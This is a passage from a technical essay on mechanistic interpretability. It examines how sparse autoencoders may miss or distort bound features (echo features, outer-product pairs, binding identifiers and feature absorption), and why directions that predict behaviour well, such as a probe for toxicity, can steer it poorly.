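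A dictionary with echo features can therefore describe these states well. But the researchers supplied the roles, and their tensor products were flexible enough to fit well even if no single matrix links the duplicates. More relevant is an exploratory experiment in which Zhang and McCoy left some filler–role pairs out of the fit, and report that the approximation generalised to them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's Othello probe also links the directions for different squares, but it too needs labelled data. It remains unclear whether an autoencoder trained without labels finds echo features in a language model.

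Duplicates can also have a simpler cause, called feature splitting. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), larger dictionaries often contain many versions of a feature that smaller ones already have, each more selective than the original. The angle between the duplicates' vectors should distinguish the two causes. Split versions of a concept, which differ only in context, should have similar vectors, while v and Av should be nearly perpendicular, with the same A for every concept.

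### Up to a million pairs

Binding by a projected outer product produces far more vectors. Let π be the linear map that compresses the table xyᵀ to the width of the layer. Then

r = π(xyᵀ) = Σ aᵢbⱼπ(vᵢvⱼᵀ), where the sum runs over all i and j

Each ordered pair of concepts has its own vector π(vᵢvⱼᵀ), which makes m² candidates. For m = 1,000 and a sample of 10 million states, the numbers are:

| Code | Vectors to find | Expected occurrences of each |
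|---|---|---|
| x alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| x + Ay | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| π(xyᵀ) | 1,000,000 | 10 |

A dictionary with a million entries would be hard to read, and ten examples are probably too few to learn an entry. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Some real combinations are more common than others, so a dictionary would probably contain the common pairs and miss the rare ones.

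There are m² vectors only if x and y can each be any of the m concepts. If y is always one of two fixed roles, such as subject and object, there are just 2m vectors, as with role matrices.

Some evidence supports the premise that networks bind by multiplication. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) compares formulas that predict a scene's embedding from the properties of its two objects. Additive formulas could identify which properties were present, but not which objects. Formulas with products identified the objects too, and worked best for models that generalised to unseen combinations. These results concern the form of the embedding, and don't show that a dictionary learner would find a separate vector for each pair.

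Wattenberg and Viégas saw possible signs of such pairs in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It had one entry for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single entry for English prepositions. An autoencoder may produce entries like these even if the network only adds features.

### Why an autoencoder may prefer pairs

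Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the total strength of their active dictionary entries. Suppose "red" and "circle" have perpendicular vectors of length one. Representing red + circle with separate entries takes a total strength of 2, while a single entry of length one pointing along the diagonal takes only √2, or about 1.41. With ten colours and ten shapes, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by learning 100 entries for colour-shape pairs instead of 20 for the individual colours and shapes, if its dictionary is large enough.

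In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this with four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Each input contained one x and one y, like a colour and a shape. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, placing x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on the compressed states mostly learned the diagonal directions, which represent pairs such as x₁ with y₁. This happened whether the two active features had equal or independent strengths.

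Commenters objected that the autoencoders had only learned the structure of the data. With equal strengths, every state lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals describe the data better than the axes do. Anders agreed that the autoencoders were not really learning composed features in that experiment.

The objection is weaker when the strengths a and b are independent. The states then fill a square and vary equally in every direction, but the penalty still favours the diagonals. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the axis entries need a total strength of a + b, which averages 1. The diagonal entries need √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94.

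Inputs with only one feature change the balance, because a diagonal dictionary represents them with √2 times the strength. In this toy geometry, the diagonal dictionary has the lower penalty only if more than about 78 per cent of inputs contain both features. In another experiment, only 25 per cent did, and the autoencoders found the true features more often, but not reliably. The penalty favours the true features in this case, so training probably got stuck in poor solutions when it failed, as one commenter had suggested.

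Dictionary entries for pairs are therefore weak evidence of outer-product binding, because the inputs here were plain sums. A better test is whether a pair's vector is a sum of parts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a finding by Leask and colleagues that one dictionary entry can often be approximated as a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents". The sparsity penalty would produce such entries, since it merges vectors that the network adds. Under outer-product binding with a random projection, the vector π(red·circleᵀ) would generally not be the sum of a vector for "red" and one for "circle".

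PolySAE describes feature pairs without a separate entry for each by generating their interaction vectors from shared directions. If a dictionary's pair vectors came from outer products, factoring them similarly could make the million candidates manageable.

### Entries that disappear in context

An autoencoder can also describe a general concept incompletely. In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding in cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, an entry for prepositions might not respond to prepositions in scientific texts because another entry covers those. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that sparse reconstruction can favour splitting, absorption and merging even when researchers know the features that generated the data. Such entries may therefore reflect the training objective and dictionary size as well as the network.

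Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how active entries change when features combine. In a toy model with 70 known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders behaved additively, so the entries active for two features together were close to the combined set of those active for each alone. They then compared the entries active at a noun with and without one or more adjectives before it, as in "yellow shovel" and "shovel". In language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, adding adjectives typically deactivated 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original entries.

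Neither interference nor absorption fully explains the loss. Bolik and colleagues found similar patterns with Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost entries had been active in an earlier layer, so some of the information had been present and may already have been used. Adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position and changes the word before it, which could alter some entries regardless of meaning.

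This is evidence that the entries for "yellow shovel" are not simply those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". Many kinds of dependence on context could produce the same result, so it isn't evidence for m² bound pairs.

The prediction about rare combinations has some indirect support. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), autoencoder dictionaries are organised around the most common short sequences of tokens. The most common tokens have their own entries, and less common tokens share entries. But frequency affects all features this way, whether or not the network built them by binding.

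Reconstruction errors also show that dictionaries leave something out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes predictable structure in these errors and cites an experiment in which removing them from a circuit model severely disrupted the model. The errors may include unlearned features, dense structure that a sparse dictionary cannot describe, and distortions that the autoencoder introduces, so they don't show that the missing features are rare pairs.

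### Identifiers without a fixed direction

Binding identifiers, the vectors that mark "Ann" and "pie" as a pair, could be harder for a dictionary learner to find than rare pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these vectors could be effectively random in each text, as long as different pairs have clearly different identifiers. If 1,000 texts each used two new identifiers, each of the 2,000 vectors would appear in only one text, and the learner would have no recurring direction to find.

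The evidence from short lists contradicts this extreme version. Feng and Steinhardt averaged identifiers, and Dai and colleagues used regression to find a grid. Both results require identifiers that are at least partly consistent between texts.

Even a stable identifier may not produce a useful dictionary entry. Dai and colleagues had labels for the order of the people and relations, but an autoencoder has no such labels. Even if it found the right directions, it might divide a gradual change in position into several entries, and an entry meaning "second pair" would not identify who or what was in that pair. These experiments do not show whether autoencoders miss identifiers in practice.

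### Predicting behaviour and changing it

Echo features could also make a good probe a poor steering vector. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical example, one transformer layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v be the vector for toxic content. After this layer, v represents toxicity in the current token and Av represents toxicity in the previous one. Suppose researchers train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. The component along v is then always zero, so the probe learns Av and may predict toxic output very well.

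Later layers may depend more on the current token. For illustration, let their score for a toxic next word be 3 times the component along v plus 1 times the component along Av, and let the two vectors be perpendicular. Moving the state by one unit in different directions changes the score as follows:

| Direction | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Av, from the last-token probe | 1.00 |
| (v + Av)/√2, from a probe on several tokens | 2.83 |
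| v | 3.00 |
| (3v + Av)/√10, the most effective direction | 3.16 |

The last-token probe has less than a third of the maximum effect. One would need to experiment to find the mixture of v and Av that reduces toxicity efficiently.

There is good evidence from trained models for the general gap between predicting and controlling. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions ranged from the mean difference, which joins the average states of the two classes, to a discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which states of the same class vary widely. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

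In all six model-concept pairs, the best probe was closer to the discriminant than the best steering direction was. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and an intermediate direction worked better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

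Variation within each class can explain such a gap without echo features. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The discriminant points along (1/9, 1), because it puts less weight on the noisier first coordinate. If the model's behaviour depends equally on both coordinates, a step in that direction has about 22 per cent less effect than a step of the same length along (1, 1). Both explanations can be true, since some of the variation may come from information copied from other tokens.

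The mean difference isn't always the better steering vector. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received conflicting instructions. The mean difference separated the classes best, but steering with it gave a behavioural score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised the score from 0.132 to 0.530. In the toxicity example, too, the best steering vector combines several vectors for one concept. But averaging may also have helped by cancelling features specific to each kind of conflict. Neither paper's results establish that echo features cause the gap.

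When vectors are combined, their effects on behaviour may not add. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping or removing different subsets of an autoencoder's features while leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If removing v lowers a toxicity score by 2, removing Av lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 5, the interaction is 2, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Measuring each vector's effect separately would then not be enough to choose the best mixture, even if the state is an exact sum.
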